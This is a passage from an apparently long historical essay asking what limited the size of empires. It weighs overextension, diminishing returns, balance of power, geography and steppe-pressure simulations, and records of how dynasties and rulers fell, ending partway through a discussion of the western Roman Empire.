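| 1,250 | 4.9 | 491 | 409 | 82 |
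| 1,500 | 7.1 | 707 | 707 | 0 |

Between 1,000 and 1,500 kilometres, each new conquest loses money, but total revenue keeps rising and the treasury still shows a surplus. A ruler at 1,400 kilometres may therefore feel secure. If unrest then raises holding costs by a fifth, the break-even radius falls to 1,250 kilometres and he suddenly runs a deficit. Overextension can thus build up for a long time before it causes an abrupt crisis. Rulers also have reasons to expand too far. Plunder arrives at once, while garrison costs continue indefinitely, and a victorious general gains glory even from a province that loses money.

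Gilpin's rule is close to circular, because any border can count as the place where costs met benefits, and any empire that later shrank can be said to have expanded too far. To avoid this, a historian would have to measure revenue and the cost of holding territory before the decline, and look for empires with equally bad finances that survived. Sng's revenue figures meet the first requirement better than most evidence, because they fall well before the great rebellions. But they cover only one empire, and Sng already knew its fate.

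The rule also doesn't separate internal limits from external checks, because the cost of holding a province includes paying both the soldiers who keep its people obedient and those who keep a neighbour out. Unless the accounts list them separately, overextension is compatible with either explanation.

Some empires also gave up conquests that were going badly. Trajan conquered Mesopotamia for Rome in 116, and his successor Hadrian gave it up the following year. Rome then held most of its other provinces for centuries. A theory of overextension has to explain why some rulers withdrew in time and others did not.

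### Kennedy's warning and Collins's forecast

The historian Paul Kennedy gave the best-known account of overextension in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers the five centuries from 1500. In his account, a country's military power follows its share of the world's wealth, with a delay. As other economies catch up, the leading state still has the commitments it took on when it was relatively richer. It spends more on defence and less on investment, which speeds up its relative decline. Kennedy called the result "imperial overstretch". He traced it in Habsburg Spain and in Britain, and warned that the United States now had more interests and obligations than it could defend at once.

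The Soviet Union broke up four years later, leaving the United States without an equal. Kennedy had described Soviet economic weakness at length but had not forecast a break-up. American military spending was about 6 per cent of national output in the mid-1980s, while many Western estimates put the Soviet share at 15 per cent or more. By that measure the Soviet Union was the more overstretched of the two, so the outcome does not refute his mechanism. But the theory is little help in predicting when a burdened power will give way, or which of two will. The United States also cut its military spending to about 3 per cent of output by the end of the 1990s, which suggests that decline is not inevitable if a government can reduce its burden.

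The sociologist Randall Collins forecast Soviet decline in lectures in 1980 and in print in 1986. He argued that states gain from having more people and resources than their enemies, and from having enemies on few sides. States with enemies on many sides tend to weaken, and a state that projects force far from home strains its budget until it can no longer hold its own territory together. By 1980 the Soviet Union faced richer and more populous opponents in Europe, Asia and North America, so Collins expected it to lose its power over the coming decades. He also noted that its fifteen republics already had their own governments, which could take over if the central government failed.

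His forecast is the best single piece of evidence for overextension because it was not made in hindsight. But it is only one case, and the period it covers is long and loosely defined. It also depends heavily on rivals, since the Soviet Union would have had far less reason to maintain the forces that strained it without hostile powers on several fronts.

### Diminishing returns to complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter traced the rising cost to government itself. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, which makes them more complex. The first additions bring large benefits at little cost. Later ones bring less benefit for the money, because a society usually adopts the cheapest solutions first. Eventually it spends heavily just to maintain what it has. It then has no reserves for a bad harvest or an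 invasion, and its provinces may decide they would be better off on their own.

Rome was one of Tainter's main examples. Its early conquests paid for themselves. After taking the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, Rome stopped collecting its direct tax on citizens. Once there were few rich neighbours left to conquer, the state had to pay its army from each year's harvest. Emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins, and by about 270 the main silver coin was less than 5 per cent silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them. According to Tainter, the state in the western half of the empire eventually cost many of its subjects more than they got from it.

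However, complexity and its benefits are both difficult to measure. Tainter supported his claim with many examples of diminishing returns, which show that the pattern is common but not that it brought down a particular empire. Diminishing returns also need not become losses, because a state can stop adding officials when the next one is not worth his salary.

A state can even survive by becoming simpler. In the seventh century, Arab armies took Syria and Egypt, the richest provinces of the Byzantine Empire. The government cut soldiers' pay and came to rely more on troops who lived off the land in the provinces. Cities shrank and fewer coins circulated, but the empire lasted another eight centuries. Tainter himself later used it as an example of a society that survived by simplifying.

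Qing China fits the theory less well, because its administration failed to grow. It had about the same number of magistrates in 1850 as in 1700, despite a far larger population, and the official tax burden fell. Counting the illegal surcharges as a hidden cost of government would bring the case closer to Tainter's account. But a theory that explains decline by too many officials in Rome and too few in China needs an independent way to determine the right number.

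### Scale against diversity

In a 1997 article and in *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treated the size of countries as a trade-off. A large country spreads the cost of courts, armies and other public services among more taxpayers. But its people also differ more in language, religion and preferences, and one government can't suit them all.

In a simplified version of their reasoning, the cost per person in a country of n million people is

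F/n + hn

F is the fixed cost of government, and h is the rate at which dissatisfaction grows with size. The combined cost per person is lowest when the population n, in millions, is √(F/h). If F is 400 and h is 0.04, the best population is 100 million. If the danger of war raises F to 1,600, the best population doubles to 200 million. If peace lowers F to 100, the best population falls to 50 million.

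According to this argument, rivals can make states larger. People put up with a distant government they dislike because it protects them from a worse one, and they have less reason to stay when the danger passes. Alesina and Spolaore thought peace and open trade helped explain why the number of countries rose from 74 in 1946 to more than 190 by the end of the century. An empire that defeated its last rival would save on defence but lose one of the main benefits it offered its provinces.

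Most people in empires never chose to belong to them. Alesina and Spolaore considered this, and expected rulers who cared mainly about their own revenue to build larger states than their subjects wanted. Diversity would then limit an empire only where unhappy subjects could organise and fight. Rulers could also reduce the discontent that diversity caused by treating groups differently, as the Ottomans did when they let Christian and Jewish communities run many of their own affairs. This kept the peace cheaply, but it also preserved local leaders who could later lead a secession.

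### Did growing states need better records?

If size makes a state harder to control, better ways of handling information might let it grow further. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in the Seshat databank. They used 414 records of polities, mostly spaced a century apart, and nine measures of complexity. These cover scale, such as population, territory and the size of the capital, as well as the handling of information and exchange, such as writing, texts and money.

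Principal component analysis combines correlated measures into a few independent scores. Here, the first score rises with all nine measures and accounts for 77 per cent of the variation. The second is high when a polity's writing and money are advanced for its size, and low when they lag behind it. As the first score rises, the average second score falls, then rises, then falls again. It would have stayed level if scale and information had always grown in step.

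Shin and colleagues infer that polities at first grew mainly in size. Past a "scale threshold", which Upper Egypt reached in about 3600 BC, writing and money improved faster than polities grew. Past an "information threshold", polities again grew mainly in size. The researchers suggest that a polity whose records were too simple found it hard to grow further, and that this could help explain collapses with no evident external cause.

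The evidence is only suggestive. The second score accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation, and the curve is an average over polities that took different paths, especially between the two thresholds. The data also can't show that better records caused the later growth. A state that expects to grow may invest in records first, and one that has conquered literate neighbours may adopt their record-keeping. Some large American states grew without writing, although the Inka kept accounts on knotted cords.

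Even if the threshold is real, it came too early to explain why the largest empires stopped growing. Susiana, in what is now south-western Iran, was near it in about 3000 BC, some 2,500 years before the Persian empire. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert write in *Social Scale and Collective Computation* that crossing it allows "more or less unlimited growth in scale". This conflicts with Sng's account of China unless the two concern different kinds of information. Writing and money let a government record what its officials report, but do not reveal whether the reports are true. Qing China had both, and centuries of experience keeping tax registers, but its emperors still could not tell how much their magistrates collected.

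## Did rivals keep empires small?

The Qing lost revenue to their own officials for a century but kept nearly all their land, partly because few neighbours were strong enough to take it. Many other empires faced enemies of their own size. Weaker states balance when they arm or form alliances to stop the strongest from dominating them. Balance-of-power theory predicts that a state close to dominance will provoke such an alliance, which will usually stop it. If that is right, rivals alone could explain why no empire ever took over the world.

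A coalition against the strongest state can fail because each member would prefer to let the others do the fighting. Suppose the strongest state has a strength of 40 and three rivals have 20 each. Together the three win by 60 to 40, but if one stays neutral, the sides are equal. If the strongest state conquers one rival and can use all its resources, it has 60 against 40, and the last two are too weak even together. But if garrisons and revolts use up everything the conquest brings in, the conqueror still has only 40 and the last two can match it. Rivals therefore have to unite early, unless conquered land is hard to govern.

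### How often did balancing fail?

The political scientist William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested the theory in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). Most of the evidence for it came from modern Europe, so they wrote eight case studies of other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases included Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, and the Aztec and Inka empires. They found no general tendency towards balance.

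A coalition once slowed Assyria's advance, but it did not last. In 853 BC about a dozen kings fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria. A century later, Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, whose king paid Assyria to rescue him. Assyria destroyed Damascus and then Israel, and by 671 BC its army had reached Egypt. Seeking an ally against one power could also help that ally become dominant. In 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon, and within about 70 years Rome controlled most of the Greek world.

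Wohlforth and his colleagues blamed such failures on states that left the fighting to others, uncertainty about who was the main threat, and rulers who could not copy a stronger enemy's reforms. They thought that dominance lasted only if the conqueror could administer what it took and no new great power could arrive from outside the region.

According to Oxford University Press (2019), *The Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years and finds balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Europe was exceptional because no single power dominated it. The count depends on how one sets the boundaries of a system, since the Greek cities can be counted as their own system or as part of Persia's. A balanced outcome also doesn't prove that balancing caused it, because mountains can keep states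 apart without any alliance.

A review essay described in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* concludes that this kind of evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might still hold, but only if it separates what states try to do from what happens in the system as a whole, because states may often resist a rising power and still lose.

### Qin and the European bids for dominance

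In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui asked why the kingdom of Qin conquered all its rivals when no European state did the same. Both regions began with many competing states that made and broke alliances. Hui argued that balancing and the rising cost of expansion held ambitious states back in both places, but that conquerors could overcome these restraints by reforming their own government and keeping their enemies divided.

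From 356 BC the government of the Chinese state of Qin registered households, conscripted peasants and rewarded soldiers with land and rank for killing enemies. It placed appointed officials over conquered districts, so each conquest supplied more grain and soldiers. A coalition against Qin failed in 318 BC, but another forced it to give back land in 296 BC. In 284 BC Qin joined several other states to crush Qi, Qin's strongest rival in the east. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered the remaining six states one after another, and Qi stayed neutral until it was the only one left.

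European rulers who sought dominance tended to weaken themselves at home. They hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold offices, so a long war left them in debt and with officials they could not dismiss. Philip II of Spain stopped payments to his creditors in 1557, 1575 and 1596. Napoleon, with mass conscription and a modern administration, came closer to success, but his enemies learned from his methods and eventually fought him together.

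The main difficulty for Hui's account is that Qin's rivals made similar reforms, as *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) points out. Hui can reply that Qin carried them further, but it is hard to judge how far was enough without knowing who won. Qin's collapse is clearer evidence about internal limits. Qin had no equal left in China after 221 BC, yet its dynasty fell to revolts and civil war within 15 years.

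### Why nobody rebuilt Rome

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel estimated that Rome ruled about four-fifths of all Europeans at its height, a share that no later state came near. He examined the later powers that might have rebuilt an empire of that size, from Justinian and Charlemagne to the Habsburgs and Napoleon, and concluded that history would have had to go very differently for any of them to succeed.

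The early attempts to rebuild an empire in western Europe failed largely for internal reasons. After the western Roman Empire fell, its tax system decayed, and kings paid their warriors with land. Local lords and bishops then controlled most of the wealth and soldiers that a king needed. No other ruler in western Europe matched Charlemagne's power around 800, and his grandsons, not a coalition of rivals, divided his empire in 843.

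By the sixteenth century, Europe had several states of similar strength. The Habsburg emperor Charles V inherited a huge realm, but had to fight France, the Ottomans and the Protestant princes of Germany. In 1536 Francis I of France allied with the Ottoman sultan against him. Charles eventually divided his lands between his son and his brother. Rivals therefore explain Europe's division in 1550 much better than its division in 850.

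### Testing the effect of geography

Mountains and seas may have protected Europe's separate states in both periods. Jared Diamond's "fractured land" hypothesis, the best-known version of this argument, holds that mountains, forests and a broken coastline divided Europe while China had one great connected plain. Critics object that China is more mountainous than Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite a measure by which mountains cover over 37 per cent of modern China and little more than 10 per cent of Europe, but they argue that where mountains are matters more than how much land they cover. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France, whereas China's highest ground lies mostly to the south and west of its northern plain.

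Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to corner, and made every hexagon an independent polity in 1000 BC. In each five-year step, hexagons with better farmland were more likely to fight a neighbour. Each side's chance of winning the disputed hexagon was

[Y / (Y + Y′)] × [1 / (1 + b)]

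Here Y is a polity's total farm output, Y′ is its enemy's, and b is how much terrain or climate hinders conquest. On flat, temperate land b is zero, and every war ends with one side conquering the other. In very rugged country b is 2, so two-thirds of wars end with no conquest. A polity three times as rich as its enemy would win 75 per cent of wars on flat, temperate land but only 25 per cent in very rugged country.

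They ran the simulation 30 times up to AD 1500. They measured unity by the inverse of Taagepera's effective number of polities, so a single state scores 1 and five equal states score 0.2. China passed 0.5 by about AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, when Western Europe was still at about 0.2. They then removed either the obstacles, the differences in farmland, or both.

| Version of the simulation | China | Western Europe |
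|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles, real farmland | Almost unified by 1500 | Still divided |
| Real obstacles, equal farmland | Almost unified by 1500 | Still divided |
| No obstacles, real farmland | Unifies first | Unifies a few centuries later |
| No obstacles, equal farmland | Unifies at a similar pace to Europe | Unifies at a similar pace to China |

The location of either the mountains or the good farmland is thus enough to make China unify first. The simulation also helps explain why Rome had no successor. When the simulation started from the map of AD 250 and a crisis broke up the Roman Empire, no state ever restored the empire, whereas China reunified after every collapse.

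The test is less informative about whether rivals or internal decay kept Europe divided. In the simulation, a border hexagon's chance of seceding is a small constant multiplied by its obstacle b and the number of border hexagons its polity holds. The versions without obstacles set b to zero, which removes secession, an internal limit, along with the barriers that protected rivals. The researchers chose a low constant so that secession would not be the main cause of Europe's division. Even so, a state holding all of western Europe would have to conquer about 90 hexagons every 250 years to replace its losses, compared with 22 for a state holding China.

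The simulation also has some obvious failures. It doesn't produce the Mongol Empire. In its basic form it fills sub-Saharan Africa with large, lasting states, although before 1500 few real states there, outside Ethiopia, lasted long. It also puts the great American empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and the Andes. The researchers brought Africa and the Americas closer to history by adding tropical disease, a later start for African states and the slow spread of maize. These corrections are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the errors.

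The polities in the simulation never form alliances, so it shows that a region can stay divided without deliberate balancing. The researchers suspect that including alliances would strengthen their results. In Europe, weaker states had partners strong enough to make resistance worthwhile. In China, the researchers argue, a dominant northern state encouraged bandwagoning, in which the weak join the strongest side because resistance looks hopeless.

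China's history supports only part of this. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of regions with three great powers, finds that the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. In one of its cases, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, Shu and Wu allied against the northern kingdom of Wei, but the north had too many people and too much grain for them to hold it off. Wei conquered Shu in 263, and Wei's successor state conquered Wu in 280.

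China did not stay unified either. It was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911, or about 54 per cent of the time. Geography can explain why China kept reunifying, but not why it kept breaking up.

### Threats from outside the region

In two economic models, outside enemies explain why some regions are unified and others divided. Levine and Modica argue in *Survival of the Weakest* (2022) that competing states naturally end up under one ruler unless outsiders interfere. They similarly found in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013) that one state usually dominates if outsiders have little influence.

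Levine and Modica's 2022 model contains two societies, each with its own land. Either one society rules both territories or each rules its own. Occasionally a group within one of them starts a war of conquest or a revolt, and the result depends on the effort of both sides and on the strength of outsiders. Levine and Modica assume that outsiders help rebels against a dominant state and make conquest harder when power is divided. The outsiders must be able to interfere in the region while being hard to attack. The main example is England after about 1400, because ships could carry its armies to the Continent and defend its short coast.

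As a simplified example, suppose that in each century a divided region has a 30 per cent chance of falling to one conqueror, and a unified region has a 10 per cent chance of splitting. In the long run the region is unified for 30/(30 + 10), or three-quarters, of the time. If strong outsiders swap the two chances, it is unified for only a quarter of the time. In the full model wars are rare, which makes the difference much larger.

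Levine and Modica checked the model against 15 periods in the history of India, China and Europe. They measured the strength of outsiders mainly by comparing populations on either side of barriers that invaders had crossed in only one direction. One state dominated in all four periods with weak outsiders, and power was divided in ten of the eleven with strong outsiders. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties (589–906), which was unified.

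This is an impressive score, but Levine and Modica drew the regions, chose the periods and classified the outsiders knowing what had happened. Some of their classifications are debatable. They call China's outsiders weak from 1280 to 1839, because so many Mongols had left Mongolia to settle in the lands they conquered. Yet Mongols captured a Ming emperor in battle in 1449, and the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, took Beijing in 1644. The model also leaves out conquests like the Manchus', because its outsiders can help to break up an empire but can't take it over.

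Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that a severe threat from one side favours a single empire, while smaller threats from several sides favour several states. China's main threat came from the steppe to the north, whereas Europe faced enemies from the steppe, the Mediterranean and Scandinavia.

The reasoning depends on armies losing strength with distance. Suppose a continent 2,000 kilometres long can support armies with a total strength of 100, and an army loses half its strength on a march of 1,000 kilometres. The continent can form one empire or two equal states, each with a strength of 50 and a capital near its outer frontier.

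| Threat | One empire | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of 80 at one end | Puts its capital near that end and holds with 100 | The frontier state has only 50 and falls |
| Strength of 40 at each end | Sends 50 each way from the middle, 25 arrives, and both ends fall | Each holds its own end with 50 |

The empire in the second row could keep half its army permanently at each end, but then its frontier generals might rebel. Rome dealt with this by having more than one emperor. From 286 one usually ruled in the west and another in the east, and after 395 the two halves were never reunited. The Ming, who had one main enemy, moved their capital north to Beijing, close to the frontier.

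Ko and colleagues also tested the idea on China's history in their working paper *Unified China; Divided Europe*. They found that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with an increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run chance of unification. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade, so the total effect would be about 16 to 21 points. Part of this link may exist because a unified China was a richer target and probably kept better records of attacks.

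A strong enemy keeps a region divided in Levine and Modica's model, but in Ko and colleagues' model it unites the region if it attacks from only one side. The Sui and Tang dynasties fit the second model and contradict the first. India is the opposite case because, as Levine and Modica point out, it also faced a threat from one direction, the north-west, but was divided for most of its history. Ko and colleagues could answer that the threat to India was less severe or less constant, though that would need measuring. There are only three large regions to compare, so almost any two factors can be made to fit most of the record.

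### Enemies that made empires larger

Rivals can also make empires grow. In *A theory for formation of large empires*, Turchin (2009) counted more than sixty "mega-empires" of at least a million square kilometres between 3000 BC and AD 1800, with the highest concentration in eastern Asia. He proposed that farmers and nomads on either side of a steppe frontier drove each other to form larger states, a process he called "mirror empires".

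The process begins with raids by nomads on horseback, who could attack a village and leave before its defenders gathered. Farming states that joined forces therefore survived more often than those that didn't. A larger farming state could guard its frontier and refuse to trade or pay tribute. Small bands of nomads could no longer get much from it, so they had to combine too. Their larger confederation was a greater threat to the farmers, which gave the farmers more reason to unite. The timing in China fits this account well. Qin completed its conquests in 221 BC, and in about 209 BC a new ruler, Modu, began to unite the Xiongnu on the other side of the frontier.

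In a separate study of warfare, Turchin reports that over 90 per cent of the largest historical empires arose in regions he classifies as steppe frontiers. Judging by what happened to the people of conquered cities, he finds that genocide was about ten times as frequent in wars across these frontiers as in wars between culturally similar groups. This danger would have given farmers a strong reason to accept a large and distant government.

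The clearest exceptions are Rome, Charlemagne's empire, the Khmer empire in South-East Asia and the Inka empire. Rome and the Inka show that a state could grow very large without the steppe nearby. The 90 per cent share is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the settled world counts as steppe frontier. If most of it does, most empires would have arisen there even if the steppe had no effect.

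In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe...*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem by comparing places with and without large states. They divided the land into squares of about 100 by 100 kilometres and recorded, every 100 years from 1500 BC to AD 1500, whether each square lay inside a polity of more than 100,000 square kilometres. Places nearer the steppe, and places with a longer history of farming, had large states for more of that time. They also accounted for rough terrain and potential crop yields.

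But distance from the steppe is only a stand-in for the intensity of warfare. Trade, horses and new weapons also came across the steppe, and these could have helped states grow without a constant threat. The size threshold is a tenth of Turchin's, so many of the states were smaller than the empires he set out to explain. James Bennett's computer simulation of Old World empires does not settle the question either, because its rules already include steppe pressure.

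Simulations by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues partly challenge Turchin's theory. In their basic simulation, the steppe has no special role, and China unifies anyway. When they added steppe routes and nomadic herding, China unified only slightly faster. Steppe enemies may therefore have hastened China's unification without being necessary for it. However, all ten dynasties that ruled most of China proper began north of the Yangtze, in the half of the country closer to the steppe. Turchin's theory would predict this, but that half also had the best early farmland.

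### Could rivals set a limit for the whole world?

Rivals explain much of the difference in empire size between regions, especially why Europe stayed divided after about 1500. They don't explain well why there was a worldwide limit before then, because no worldwide balance of power existed. For example, no European coalition kept Han China out of Europe. Han China and Rome knew of each other but never fought, and neither could have sent an army to help the other's enemies.

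If only rivals limited empires, an empire that dominated its region should have kept expanding into the next one. Ming China had no equal among the settled states of East Asia, and Korea and Vietnam made no alliance against it. The Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407 and abandoned it twenty years later, after a long revolt. Vietnam was far weaker than China, but the Ming gave it up because holding it cost more than they were willing to pay, which is an internal limit.

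The evidence on enlargement further weakens the case that rivals generally limited the size of empires. It also fits Alesina and Spolaore's point that provinces have less reason to stay once the danger has passed. In Levine and Modica's model, by contrast, a world empire's dominance should last because there would be no outsiders to support a revolt. But the model has only two territories and does not make a larger realm harder to govern, so it could not reveal an internal limit even if there was one.

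Once European fleets connected the continents, rivals could oppose an empire almost anywhere. Britain won large territories from France in North America in the Seven Years' War (1756–63). When thirteen of Britain's American colonies rebelled, France, Spain and the Dutch all went to war with Britain. According to Levine and Modica, 8,000 French soldiers fought beside 11,000 Americans in the decisive battle, with a French fleet in support. Balancing across an ocean clearly succeeded in this case, and Britain lost the colonies, but it later built the largest empire in history.

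## What ended the largest empires?

A historian could call Britain's loss of its American colonies an internal breakdown or a victory for its rivals. Historians can sort such cases more consistently by asking whether a rival had grown stronger or the empire weaker, and whether a civil war came before the foreign defeat.

### Why the final blow misleads

Suppose an empire has a strength of 100, its main rival has a strength of 60, and the empire falls once the rival is stronger.

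| What changes | Empire | Rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival doubles its strength | 100 | 120 | Falls to an external cause |
| The empire loses half its strength | 50 | 60 | Falls to an internal cause |
| The empire loses a quarter | 75 | 60 | Survives |
| The rival gains half as much again | 100 | 90 | Survives |
| Both of these smaller changes happen | 75 | 90 | Falls |

In every row where the empire falls, the chronicles record a lost war. In the last row, neither change would have been enough alone, so there was no single real cause.

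A civil war is stronger evidence of internal decay if it starts before the first serious foreign defeat, because losing a war discredits a ruler and encourages challengers. Historians could attribute the fall of Sasanian Persia to a new enemy, a civil war or an old enemy, depending on how far back they look. Arab armies conquered Persia between 633 and 651. In the four years before the invasion, it had gone through about ten rulers as generals and members of the royal family fought over the throne. That struggle began when nobles overthrew the king in 628, near the end of a losing 26-year war against the Byzantine Empire.

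Some shocks, such as drought, are neither rivals nor internal decay. *A Simple Model of the Rise and Fall of Civilizations* (Nyman, Ormerod and Bentley, 2023) describes how the literature groups drought with warfare as "extrinsic" causes of collapse. Drought is outside a government's control, but an empire that had conquered the whole world would still face it.

### Bennett's simulation

A simulation can rerun history without a particular enemy. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, James Bennett modelled the farming states and steppe nomads of Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500. He divided the land into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres and placed a few small states where the first historical ones arose, in the Nile valley, the Fertile Crescent and later the Yellow River valley. The states then fought and grew in two-year steps, with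 no further guidance from history about who should win.

Each state has farmers and a small elite of warriors, who receive 5 per cent of what the land can support. The warriors set out from a single central depot. A logistics parameter, s, is the number of fighting warriors that one supply officer can support for each 100 kilometres. Supply officers also have to eat, so a distant campaign needs more officers to supply the officers. In a simplified version, the share of an army that is free to fight at a distance of d kilometres is

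[s / (s + 1)]^(d/100)

States start with s at 1.1, which leaves only 4 per cent of the army free to fight at 500 kilometres. At 2.1, the highest level the nomads reach, the share is 14 per cent. A state can then apply the same force about 1.7 times as far away, so a circular state could cover about 2.8 times the area. The parameter therefore sets an internal limit on size, because even a state surrounded by weak neighbours stops growing where its supplies run out.

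A state annexes a region when it can bring at least 20 per cent more warriors there than the state that holds it. If the defender has 1,000 warriors in the region, the attacker needs at least 1,200. The winner loses 10 per cent of the force it sent, and the loser 80 per cent.

Pressure from the steppe raises s. Bennett's model includes Turchin's idea that farmers and nomads drive each other to form larger states. In the standard version, nomads near the Black and Caspian Seas invent horse cavalry in 1000 BC, and it spreads across the steppe over the next five centuries. At first, tribes threaten states within 200 kilometres of the steppe. Once the farming states within a tribe's reach have more than 6 million people, tribes start to form confederations that can strike 550 kilometres away. A state that faces a more efficient enemy improves its own logistics, and its neighbours must then do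 the same.

States collapse internally through elite overproduction, in which the number of people who expect high positions outgrows the number of positions. In the simulation, warriors keep multiplying after conquest stops. When they fill 85 per cent of their places in any one region, the state splits into two factions that fight a civil war. Each faction has its own depot, but some provinces that the old capital could defend are too far from both depots, so a neighbour may take them.

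This rule gives every state a rough maximum age. The population grows by up to 1.35 per cent a year and slows as the land fills up. If it follows a simple logistic curve, the number of years it takes to rise from a share a of its limit to 85 per cent is

ln[5.67(1 − a)/a] / 0.0135

A region whose population starts at 1 per cent of its limit takes about 470 years, and one that starts a third full takes 180. These figures are close to the lifespans Bennett reports for states that nobody conquers. The first such states last about 500 years. Those that form after a civil war last about 200, because they begin with more people.

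### Every one of the largest collapsed

Bennett ran the simulation 32 times. On average, it explained 73 per cent of the variation between regions in how much of the 3,000 years they spent inside a large state. Two earlier models had explained 60 and 65 per cent. About 30 per cent of the simulated states ended in internal collapse, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest simulated empires all ended in internal collapse, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

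The largest empires did not last especially long. Conquering more land hardly delayed the crisis, because most of the elite stayed in the old core and kept competing for the same positions. To match the historical number of states, Bennett had to assume that at most one in 10,000 members of the elite moved to another region each year.

He also tried versions without nomads. States still spread, but slowly, and none became very large. In another version, military efficiency rose everywhere as the world's population grew. States became fairly large, but none could dominate, because rivals improved at the same pace. An empire could grow very large only if it had, for a time, an advantage that its neighbours lacked.

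These results are weak evidence that real empires ended the same way, because Bennett assumed internal collapse. In his model, the elite of any unconquered state eventually fills 85 per cent of its places, so a state that escapes annexation has to collapse. The lifespans also depend on the numbers he chose. Halving the maximum birth rate would double the time a region that starts a third full takes to reach its crisis, from 180 years to 360.

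The simulation's rules also prevent nomads from conquering farming states, though they can extort them. The Mongols conquered two very large states, the Jin dynasty of northern China in 1234 and the Song dynasty in the south in 1279. Bennett acknowledges this omission. If the model had allowed such conquests, some of the largest simulated states would probably have fallen to a rival.

The 73 per cent score doesn't test the causes of collapse either, because it measures where large states stood and for how long. A model in which governors rebelled, or heirs fought over the throne, might produce a similar map. The simulation also wrongly fills Europe after AD 500 with a few very large states, as in China, when in reality Europe had many small states that competed with one another. Bennett concludes that the model lacks whatever kept Europe divided. If the missing factor made rivals harder to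 conquer, the simulation understates the effect of rivals.

### Records of how states and rulers fell

The best check would be a list of real states and what ended each one. MOROS, the largest dataset of state lifespans, did not include these causes when Kemp described it in 2024, although it did mark changes of dynasty in China caused by warlords or coups. CSER plans to record the immediate cause and the main theories for each state, and to classify its end as a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a change of dynasty. Recording the immediate cause separately would help, because historians often agree on it but disagree on the theories.

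The Seshat project's Crisis Database covers periods of turmoil, whether or not the state survived them. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) analysed 168 of these crises, from prehistoric to industrial times, and concluded that there was no typical crisis. The consequences varied widely and were uncorrelated with one another. According to an earlier draft of the paper, about half of the crises led to civil war, but only about one in twenty led to collapse.

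The Seshat database records civil war, conquest and the break-up of a state separately, so in principle it could show which came first. It lists none of the three at the end of the Western Han dynasty in AD 9, when a minister, Wang Mang, took the throne after having one emperor poisoned and replacing him with an infant. In Chenla, in what is now Cambodia, a dispute within the royal family divided the kingdom after 706, according to Seshat, but its notes add that some scholars also blame attacks from Java. Tiwanaku, in the Andes, was abandoned after about 1000. Seshat lists conquest as absent there but civil war as unknown. Such gaps are common for early American states that left no written records.

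China has the best records of how individual rulers lost power. In *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang tallied how the reigns of 282 emperors ended between 221 BC and 1911.

| How the reign ended | Emperors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 152 | 53.9% |
| Members of the elite killed or removed him | 76 | 27.0% |
| Civil war | 32 | 11.3% |
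| War with a foreign power | 7 | 2.5% |
| A son or concubine killed him | 6 | 2.1% |
| Other, such as accidents and poisonous elixirs | 9 | 3.2% |

Elites removed more than ten times as many emperors as foreign wars did. Wang found that dynasties also fell mostly to members of the old regime, who knew how the government worked and where to find its granaries, weapons and maps. The founder of the Tang dynasty, for example, had been a governor under the Sui. Emperors who had named a successor were 64 per cent less likely to lose their thrones, probably because officials expected to live under the heir and had less to gain from a coup.

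However, how emperors fell is a poor guide to what ended empires. After a palace murder, the next emperor usually took over the same provinces and tax collectors, but foreign conquest often ended the dynasty. The 282 emperors Wang studied belonged to 49 dynasties. If each of the seven who fell in foreign wars was the last of his dynasty, foreign enemies ended 14 per cent of dynasties, though they removed only 2.5 per cent of emperors.

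*A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covers 1,948 rulers of 448 polities from 1046 BC onwards, including many smaller states. Of these rulers, 35.7 per cent died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4 per cent of these deaths, while relatives, ministers and invading armies caused the rest. A ruler's risk rose with war and with the number of competing states. Rivals therefore seem to have made rulers less secure even when the killer was a member of the court.

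### Why did the western Roman Empire fall?

In *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), the historian Peter Heather argued that stronger enemies brought down the western half of the empire. Archaeologists have found that much of the Roman countryside was still prosperous in the fourth century. But the small groups that lived beyond the Rhine and Danube in the first century had since combined into larger ones, partly in response to Roman attacks and wealth. In 376 pressure from the Huns drove large numbers of Goths to the Danube frontier, and more groups entered the empire between 405 and 408. The empire also had to keep many troops in the east to guard against Persia. When the Vandals took Carthage in 439, the western government lost the taxes of its richest provinces and could no longer pay for enough soldiers to recover its land.

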